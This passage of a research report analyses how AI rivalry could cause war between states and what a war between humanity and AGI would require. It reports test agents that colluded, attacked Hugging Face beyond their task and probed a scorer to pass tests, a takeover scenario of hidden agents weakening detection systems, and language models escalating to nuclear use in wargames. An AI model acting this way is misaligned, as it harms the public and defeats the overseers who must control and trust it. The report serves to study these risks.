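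China could also begin with a blockade. Taiwan imports almost all its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, and before 2026 more than a quarter of its gas came from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz. China might call the blockade a customs inspection and turn ships back without firing, as the US Navy has mostly done off Iran. The United States would then have to decide whether to escort cargo ships through. Each side could think it was only responding to the other, and neither could easily back down once a ship had sunk.

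The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for a 2023 report. Taiwan remained a self-governing democracy in most of the games, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. American forces ran out of their main long-range anti-ship missile within about a week. The results depend on the designers' assumptions, but the shortage appeared even without a second war using up American weapons.

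The war with Iran makes this worse, since the interceptors that protect ships and bases in the Gulf would also be needed in Japan and on Guam. If the United States used 1,500 more interceptors than it had planned, replacing them at 600 a year would take two and a half years, and longer if some of the new ones went to Ukraine. China has not attacked Taiwan in the nine months that American forces have been busy in the Gulf. That is some evidence against opportunism, but the test has been short, because an invasion would take long preparation and the shortage may last for years.

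A war that stayed around Taiwan would be a great-power war but not a world war. The conflict would become a world war if, for example, Russia attacked a NATO country in Europe while American aircraft and interceptors were in the Pacific. Russia could hardly launch such an attack while most of its army was fighting in Ukraine. A ceasefire there would save many lives and remove one link between the present wars, but it would give Russia time to rebuild the forces it would need to attack NATO.

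## Rivalry over artificial intelligence as a cause of war between states

China's economic rise took four decades, which gave other countries time to adjust. Artificial intelligence (AI) might shift power between states much faster, and in the bargaining model, sudden shifts are more likely to lead to war. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI, which could contribute to a war in three ways. One of them might attack to stop the other from gaining decisive power. AI might help a country find and destroy the weapons its rival would use to retaliate. Leaders who relied on AI in a crisis might also act too quickly or on bad advice.

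### Why a state might attack an AI project

The fear of decisive power is mostly about systems nobody has built yet, above all superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that the only country with superintelligence might have as overwhelming an advantage over its rivals as the conquistadors had over the Aztecs. It might develop a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's critical infrastructure, or even a way to disarm the rival's nuclear forces. If AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and a country slightly behind might never catch up.

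Rivals would have reason to fear such a project. If the developers kept control of their system, other countries would be at their mercy, and if they lost control, everyone might be in danger. In an ordinary power shift, a believable promise of restraint would remove the motive for a preventive war. With AI, such a promise might not be enough, because a government could make it sincerely and still lose control of its system.

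Suppose a leader thinks a rival's AI project has a 30 percent chance of leading to complete domination, and that bombing its data centres would cut this to 15 percent. If the leader considers nuclear war exactly as bad as domination, bombing makes sense only if it has less than about an 18 percent chance of causing such a war. If the leader puts the original danger at 10 percent and bombing would again halve it, the limit falls to about 5 percent. The decision therefore depends heavily on how powerful the leader expects AI to become, which nobody can measure in advance.

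The American AI industry is most exposed in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A blockade or invasion would interrupt the supply and probably hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, since US export controls already keep the best chips from China. China is unlikely to invade for this reason alone, but a Chinese leader who expected AI to decide the rivalry with the United States would have one more reason to act soon.

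### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the fear of attack could also keep the peace, as the fear of nuclear retaliation does. They argue that no country will race for dominance if each expects its rivals to sabotage any project that threatens them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

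In the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, a state would begin by spying on a rival's AI developers. It could then secretly degrade their work, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that was not enough, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling systems of data centres, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any country could protect itself. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

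The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a country with nuclear weapons can wait until it is attacked, while a country that relies on sabotage has to strike first, in peacetime, whenever a rival ignores its threat. The rival can then retaliate, so the threat is believable only if the country making it is willing to risk a war.

It would also be hard to know when to carry out the threat. Satellites can see a large data centre but not what it is training. Even the developers may not know how capable a new system will be, and anyone spying on them is unlikely to know more. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, warned at a conference in Hong Kong that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

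There is also no clear line between an acceptable project and an intolerable one. A nuclear test is a definite event, but AI systems improve in many small steps, each of which is a poor reason to risk a war. A state might keep putting off an attack until it was too late, or destroy a project that was harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this, listing setting thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among the open-ended problems that have no purely technical solution.

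Secret sabotage is also hard to tell from accidental failure. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of a training run are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong with the software, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. But a government that doesn't realise a rival sabotaged its project has no reason to stop, and one whose project failed by accident may blame a rival and retaliate. Open attacks avoid this confusion but carry a much higher risk of escalation, since few American presidents could ignore a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia.

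Destroying a rival's data centre would probably delay its AI project rather than end it, because companies keep copies of their models in several places and researchers remember what they have learned. The attacker would then face an angry rival with the same ambitions and better defences.

The proposal's supporters can reply that the alternatives have problems too. An agreement to stop developing dangerous AI would be hard to enforce if nobody could check compliance, and an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first might provoke the attack it was meant to make unnecessary. The threat of sabotage might also persuade countries to accept inspections, which would be safer than sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a response to the proposal, recommends relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing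 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, and want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI takes rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

### Whether states would really attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their work that if the danger of attack is greatest when leaders believe in powerful AI, experts who convince governments that AI will transform the world may be making war more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant is also dangerous, because they would be unprepared if the experts turned out to be right.

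According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of related research, uncertainty about AGI may make the pressure on leaders to act early especially strong, but may also discourage them from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

The history of nuclear programmes suggests that great powers usually refrain from attacking each other's programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's, and neither did. Israel and the United States did bomb nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, but those countries had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Covert sabotage has been less dangerous. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war. If AI follows this pattern, the United States and China are much more likely to hack each other's AI laboratories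 than to bomb them.

China has less reason to attack while it thinks it can catch up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former American official Chris McGuire says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Its motive for a preventive attack would grow if the gap suddenly widened or if China lost hope of closing the gap.

American export controls on chips are partly meant to keep China well behind in artificial intelligence. They give Washington a way to slow China without attacking it, which makes an American strike less likely. But they could also persuade China's leaders that waiting will only make them weaker, as Copeland thinks the oil embargo persuaded Japan's leaders in 1941. The comparison is far from exact, since Japan could get another large source of oil only by conquest, while China can make its own chips, though less advanced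 ones. By November 2026 Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips that Washington still let them buy, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought they were trying to build their own supply.

### Whether AI could expose nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers are the most likely to survive an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could expose the submarines by making the ocean "transparent", locate every mobile launcher, or improve missile defences enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. A country that could do all this might expect to suffer little retaliation if it started a nuclear war.

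If Kenneth Waltz is right that even a small surviving force deters, a disarming nuclear strike would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons. Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one when it attacks. The chance of destroying all eight is only 43 percent. Even at 99 percent for each submarine, there is an 8 percent chance that at least one survives, and a single American submarine carries about 90 warheads.

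AI also cannot find what sensors do not pick up. Seawater absorbs light and radio waves within a short distance, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are very quiet. Better software can recognise fainter signals, but only if enough sensors are close enough to record them. Mobile launchers on land are easier to see from satellites, though they can move between passes or hide in tunnels.

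A country hiding its weapons can use AI too. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argued in a 2023 book that AI could help create decoys and false signals to confuse an attacker's sensors. In a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubted that AI would let a state count on destroying a large rival's nuclear forces. An attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to trust an untested system with their country's survival.

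These objections are weaker for countries with small arsenals. If 31 Chinese warheads, 5 percent of the country's arsenal, survived an attack and missile defences stopped nine in ten, about three would get through. Waltz would say three are enough to deter, but a leader who already expected a war might disagree. India and Pakistan have even less protection, because neither has a reliable submarine force.

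A country might also act on a fear of vulnerability before anyone had the technology to exploit it. If Chinese leaders thought American AI was about to reveal where their missile launchers were, they could build more missiles, keep them on higher alert, or plan to fire as soon as they received a warning. More missiles would restore deterrence at some cost, but the other two responses would make an accidental war more likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage, James Fearon and colleagues, leaves open whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive abilities to more actors.

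### Language models in simulated crises

The third danger is that AI could leave leaders with less time to think, which does not require superintelligence. Armed forces are already exploring how AI could help them analyse intelligence and plan for emergencies. Faster analysis could give leaders more time, but it could also lead each side to expect a faster response from the other, leaving both with less time than before.

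Several researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play national leaders. In an early experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, a single model ran all eight imaginary countries in each simulation, choosing their actions over 14 simulated days. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

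Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear superpower. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program randomly but rarely replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this had happened.

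The table shows how often each model crossed various nuclear thresholds. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones would strike the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

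In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or put their forces on alert, but this figure does not measure nuclear use. All-out war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from the accident rule after GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

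Each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 86 percent means 12 of 14 and 64 percent means 9 of 14. A gap that size could easily be chance. The effect of deadlines is also uncertain because the games with deadlines used different crises from the games without them, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the crises.

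The list of actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them in about 650 decisions, even when it was losing badly, and this is harder to put down to chance. The American and Soviet leaders ended the Cuban missile crisis with concessions. An AI adviser that never suggested one would be dangerous even if a human made the final decision.

But the game may have encouraged this behaviour. Every game had a winner, most ended in a knockout, and nobody died when a model used a nuclear weapon. People playing a strategy game might also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders would. No humans played Payne's game, so it offers no direct comparison. He does cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But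 that study also used a game, so it cannot show how a president would use a model's advice in a real crisis.

Governments also say they will not let AI make such decisions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the United States and China agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but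 doesn't mention military decisions.

Keeping a human involved may not help much if the human has no time to think. Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge the false alarm of 1983, but he knew enough about the warning system to doubt it. An officer with three minutes to review a recommendation from a system that is usually right might approve it without questioning it.

### How AI could make war less likely

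AI could also remove some causes of war. Better analysis might narrow the gap between two rivals' estimates of who would win. AI could also make a surprise attack harder to prepare by spotting troop movements in satellite images. But each side would still have secrets that its rival's AI could not detect. Good information does not always prevent war either, as in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine even though American intelligence had correctly predicted the invasion.

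A more important benefit of AI might be in verifying that countries' AI projects follow the rules. Countries hesitate to let foreign inspectors examine these projects because the inspectors would learn valuable secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Each side would need to be sure the other had not tampered with the inspector, so the two countries might have to build it together.

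In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the AI race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers could also create conditions for rivals to cooperate. These dangers include misuse and misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with those of the people they affect.

As a simplified example, suppose each of two states values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100, and a disaster, which would harm both, at −1,000. If both hold back, neither gains or loses. If only one races, it wins but creates some risk of disaster. If both race, the risk doubles and each has an even chance of winning. When the risk from one state racing is 5 percent, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both then have an expected loss of 100, although both would have been better off holding back. When the risk from one state racing is above 10 percent,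 each does better by holding back.

Fear of losing makes cooperation harder. If the penalty for losing the race is 300 instead of 100, a state whose rival is racing will also race unless the risk is above 20 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent, each state prefers to match the other's choice, so the outcome depends on trust, and talks between the two governments could change it. Above 20 percent, trust should no longer matter, but only if both governments believe the risk is that high.

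### Talks between the United States and China

The first attempts at such talks went badly. American and Chinese officials discussed the dangers of AI in California in 2023 and again in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times reports that in Switzerland the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Interest revived in spring 2026, when Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments because it could break into computer systems.

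In September 2026 China and the United States made AI part of their regular trade consultations and held the first dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

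The channel could prevent an accident from looking like an attack. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If American agents shut down a Chinese hospital in the same way, Beijing might suspect the US government, and a quick explanation through the channel could stop it from retaliating. But Beijing would need a reason to believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The channel will therefore work better if both countries can show each other technical evidence.

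Much of the channel does not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and that Washington had tightened its controls on AI technology days earlier.

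The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. In early December the Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, still described the status of the dialogue and the channel as unclear. At the Hong Kong conference where Xue spoke, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, urged the two countries to put the channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident. Another speaker, the government adviser Gao Wen, rejected calls from American AI executives to slow down and said "development is paramount". Trump also wants to keep America's lead, so neither government is close to offering the restraint that would remove the other's reason for a preventive attack.

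## What a war between humanity and an artificial general intelligence would require

So far in this report, AI has appeared as a reason for states to fight each other. Some philosophers and computer scientists have also asked whether AI systems could themselves be one side in a war, and whether that war could be larger than the Second World War. This remains a thought experiment, since no AI system today could fight humanity, but the requirements for such a war are specific enough to compare with what existing systems do.

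Goldstein uses "war" for any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought to achieve a goal. If an AI system running a power grid failed and thousands of people froze, that would be an accident, because the system was not trying to achieve anything by failing. If a system killed everyone in an afternoon, that would be a massacre, because nobody would have had time to fight back. Total human deaths are a better measure of a war with AI than battle deaths, since software cannot die in battle. The 65 million threshold for a planetary-scale war already uses total human deaths.

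### Conflicting goals, strategy and power

Goldstein sets three conditions for a war of this kind. The AI systems must have goals that conflict with humanity's, be able to reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power.

Conflicting goals could arise by mistake. Developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly, by rewarding it for good results in training. The reward may not match what they wanted, or the system may learn a goal that produces good results in training but bad ones elsewhere. Goldstein adds that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals could all compete with people for electricity, money and control.

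Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will decide and planning around it. A chess program does this within a game, but a war would also require understanding what people believe and being able to deceive them. Goldstein thinks AI already has many of these skills, and cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 beat humans on most tests of understanding other people's beliefs and intentions.

The condition about power has a lower and an upper limit. A system much weaker than humanity could not fight a war, and a much stronger one would not need to. Goldstein compares the stronger system's position to that of people stepping on an ant-hill. In the bargaining model, a system with a 99.9 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed 0.1 percent of the prize would accept no less than 99.8 percent of it. Humanity would have almost nothing to bargain with and little chance of resisting. Goldstein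 focuses on the wide range between these extremes, where each side could seriously hurt the other. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks an all-out war could arise if an AGI and humanity were vulnerable to each other.

An AI system with only the abilities of a person could not fight a war against humanity, because one person cannot fight even a single state. AI systems could make up for this with numbers, since a company that has built one system can run thousands of copies. The number of copies that could act together therefore matters as much as how clever each one is.

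Even if war is possible across a wide range of relative strength, AI may pass through that range quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that war is possible while AI has between a tenth of humanity's military strength and ten times as much. If AI's strength doubled every year, it would cross that range in less than seven years; if it doubled every four months, in just over two. A fast crossing would leave less time for a war to start, but such a sudden shift in power also gives states a reason to fight.

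### Four versions of the war

In the simplest version, a single system fights every government. It would need weapons, electricity and repairs in many countries, and would have to stop people from shutting down the computers it ran on. The conflict would count as a war only if governments could hurt the system but not easily shut it down.

In another version, many AI systems act together. Goldstein describes how they might organize in steps, beginning with strikes against the companies that employ them. They could then pool money for research that benefits AI systems in general, make decisions by online vote, and set up a police force to protect themselves from people and hostile AI. Finally, they could collect taxes, which would bring them close to being a state. A very large corporation run by AI systems might reach the same point more directly. Governments would probably notice most of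 this, since strikes and taxes are hard to hide, so this path seems to require a tolerant or weak government.

AI systems could also fight a civil war. Goldstein imagines systems that do much of a country's work but have few or no rights, and that resist through guerrilla warfare without a central command. A weak state would be the most vulnerable, and if the AI side won there, it could form an AI state that later fought other states. Goldstein says civil wars account for most of today's wars and casualties, but because of the war in Ukraine, this is no longer true of casualties.

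The last version does not require a machine to fight. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper that restates his 2005 book, Hugo de Garis predicts a war between humans over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain. "Cosmists" want to build them, almost as a religious duty, while "Terrans" want to prevent this because artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. A third group, the "Cyborgs", want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, which Terrans consider no better. In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans know they would lose to finished artilects, so they attack before any are built. The Cosmists have expected the attack and armed themselves, and the war kills billions of people late in this century.

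De Garis gets his death toll by extending a curve from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million deaths in his chart) through the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). The result depends heavily on the points chosen. If deaths rose from 1 million in 1810 to 65 million in 1940 and kept growing at the same rate, they would reach about 4 billion by 2070. Replacing his Napoleonic figure with Levy's 2.4 million gives under 2 billion. Using only the two world wars gives about 30 billion, several times the number of people alive. Clauset found no clear change in the sizes of wars since 1823, so there may be no trend to extend.

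The Terrans' reasoning also works only if they expect a small war. De Garis writes that they would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the survival of billions of people. For someone who counts only deaths, a war that kills 5 million is worth fighting to prevent even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, but a war that kills 2 billion is worth fighting only if the chance is above 24 percent. So if both sides could kill billions, many Terrans would have a reason not to start a war, much as nuclear powers do. They might still start one if they misjudged how ready the Cosmists were.

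De Garis doesn't explain well how the two sides would get armies. His audiences split roughly evenly when he asks them to vote on whether to build artilects, but people who disagree about AI mostly live in the same countries and serve in the same armed forces. In his story, the Terrans seize a world government, which he thinks will probably exist by mid-century. Without a world government, a war over building AI would more likely be one state attacking another's AI project.

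| Version | Who fights | What it needs most | Could it kill more than 65 million people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system against all states | One AI system and every government | Control of weapons and power supplies in many countries | Yes, if governments could resist for long |
| Many systems together | A group of AI systems and many governments | A shared aim and a way to coordinate | Yes, with the worst weapons |
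| Civil war | AI systems and the government of one country | AI throughout the economy and a weak state | Unlikely unless it spread |
| Artilect war | Humans on both sides | Two armed movements with access to large arsenals | Yes, if they used nuclear or biological weapons |

Sixty-five million deaths would be about one in 128 people alive today, a small share for a war that involved all of humanity. But that many deaths would be hard to reach with the weapons people usually associate with AI. Both sides in the war in Ukraine rely heavily on drones, and at its 2025 rate that war would take nearly 700 years to kill 65 million people. To be larger than the Second World War, a war with AI would probably have to involve nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or a collapse of the food supply. People might cause such a collapse themselves, because shutting down data centres and networks to stop an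 AI system would also interrupt payments, hospitals and food deliveries.

A civil war in one country could reach the size of a world war, as the Taiping rebellion may have done. Copies of the same AI system work in many countries, so a revolt by the copies in one country might also start in others, as human revolts rarely have.

### How capable AI systems were in 2026

Existing AI systems lack the power such a war would require. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

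The best-known measure of long-term planning comes from METR, a research organisation that gives AI models software tasks and records how long the same tasks take human programmers. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that took people 4 minutes. The figure rose to 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours for the latter. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that in May Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take people about 16 hours, though METR considers measurements at that level noisy.

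A military campaign requires planning at least a year ahead. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the length of tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every five months. At that pace, models could complete tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours, around the beginning of 2029.

But the tasks are a poor model of war. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that none of them involves working with or against other agents, few require the careful use of scarce resources, and few penalize mistakes. A war would involve all three. A model could write software for days and still fail once someone tried to deceive it.

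AI also performs less impressively in ordinary work than on the benchmark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. METR itself found a similar weakness when it compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. In its test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, each with a budget of up to $10,000. People needed about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The AI agents were cheaper than people only on small budgets, up to $3,300 at best. The best two models achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. Newer models may do better, but an AI system at war would have to use far larger budgets effectively.

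There is evidence, however, that AI development is speeding up. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, and the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The speed-up shows mainly in unreleased models, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could conclude that the pace had barely changed.

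Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The measure also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. If AI's military strength did grow twice as fast, it would cross the middle range in the earlier example in a little over three years instead of nearly seven.

### The attack by test agents in July 2026

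The clearest evidence on whether AI systems can act together comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software in a closed environment, and an error had made some of the tasks impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

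The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One of them handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their work. Some risked failing their own tests to get information for the group. They did this without a government, which supports Goldstein's view that AI systems would not need one to act collectively.

But the agents attacked to get a passing score, not to gain power. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents had also badly misjudged their opponent. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, adds that the agents were not trying very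 hard to hide from people or to pursue a long-term plan.

Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* goes further and calls the incident obedience rather than rebellion, because the agents had no goals of their own and broke the rules to complete an assigned task. This is a fair description of July, but an agent with no goals of its own can still come into conflict with people if control over their computers helps it complete an assigned task.

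Cotra is much more pessimistic. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She worries that similar agents, with a longer-term aim and more care to avoid detection, could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. For that to happen, the agents' goals would have to change, and the July evidence cannot show how likely that is.

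The investigation also had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and covered mainly one week of activity, leaving out a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They had to use AI to read most of the material, and one of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was itself involved in the activity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the AI had lied to them.

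The incident is weak evidence that AI systems in general would take the same side. These agents came from one company and faced the same kind of test, so a trick that helped one helped the others. Systems working for rival firms or armies would have different tasks, and some would be defending the computers that others attacked. Humans would also be divided. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of thousands of local allies, and an AI system might find people willing to fight for it. A war might therefore have humans and AI systems on both sides.

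### Disaster without a war, and war without extinction

AI could also take control without any fighting. In Cotra's scenario, the hidden agents bring newer models into their group and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company hands more and more of its work to AI. By the time anyone notices, governments and armed forces may depend on the same AI. This could end in war only if people found out while they could still resist.

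Researchers at RAND asked a narrower question in 2025, whether AI could kill every human being if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team expected to find no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive, because humanity is too numerous and spread out.
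- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
- **Heating the planet.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. AI would have to get them made without anyone stopping it.

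Vermeer concludes that it would be immensely difficult, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. To succeed, it would need to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system already in control would not need to act quickly. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single secret attack, but it assumes that the AI has already won control, which is what a war would be fought over.

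RAND's findings are much less reassuring about a war larger than the Second World War. Such a war would have to kill more than 65 million people, which is less than 1 percent of the deaths that extinction would require. A pathogen far too weak to end humanity could kill that many. An AI system that still relied on people to run power stations and chip factories would have a strong reason not to kill most of them, but it could kill 65 million and leave more than 99 percent of humanity alive.

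## Whether humanity and such a system could settle without war

An AI system powerful enough to fight humanity might still prefer not to. In the bargaining model, a war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to divide it peacefully, however different their goals are.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, made this case in an online discussion of a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, which Leong (2024) had shared in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, because power over people would help with a wide range of misaligned goals. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would apply to large countries, which also have goals that others don't share and would benefit from more power, yet rarely try to take over the world. He thinks what they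 would lose in a war deters them more than morality does. Economists' models of war allow for two sides that care nothing for each other, so in his view misalignment does not make AI a special case.

The comparison with countries did little to persuade Dung. He thinks a single powerful agent that cared nothing about people's freedom or welfare would probably try to take control of them, though he finds the outcome harder to predict if AI is divided or cares about people a little. Barnett had partly anticipated this. He wrote that one could pick out a group of people who own more than 99 percent of the world's wealth, and that they do not seize the rest largely because they aren't organised as a group. AI systems might be just as disorganised. But copies of one system may organise much more easily than rich people do, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

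*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to suggest another peaceful outcome, in which a misaligned AGI avoids people. Animals that could injure each other often keep apart. But an AGI would find it hard to keep its distance while its computers were in human cities and ran on human power stations.

A peaceful settlement could also leave people with a very small share of the world's income and land. Barnett thinks the most likely result is roughly that people receive less than 1 percent of world income but live well, which he considers acceptable. One percent of an economy 100 times as large as today's would equal all of today's income. The economy would take about 156 years to grow that much at 3 percent a year, and about 25 years at 20 percent. The amount of land will not grow with the economy. Farming takes up about a third of the world's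 land, so people who kept only 1 percent of all land would need to find new ways of producing food or buy it from AI.

### Disagreement about who would win

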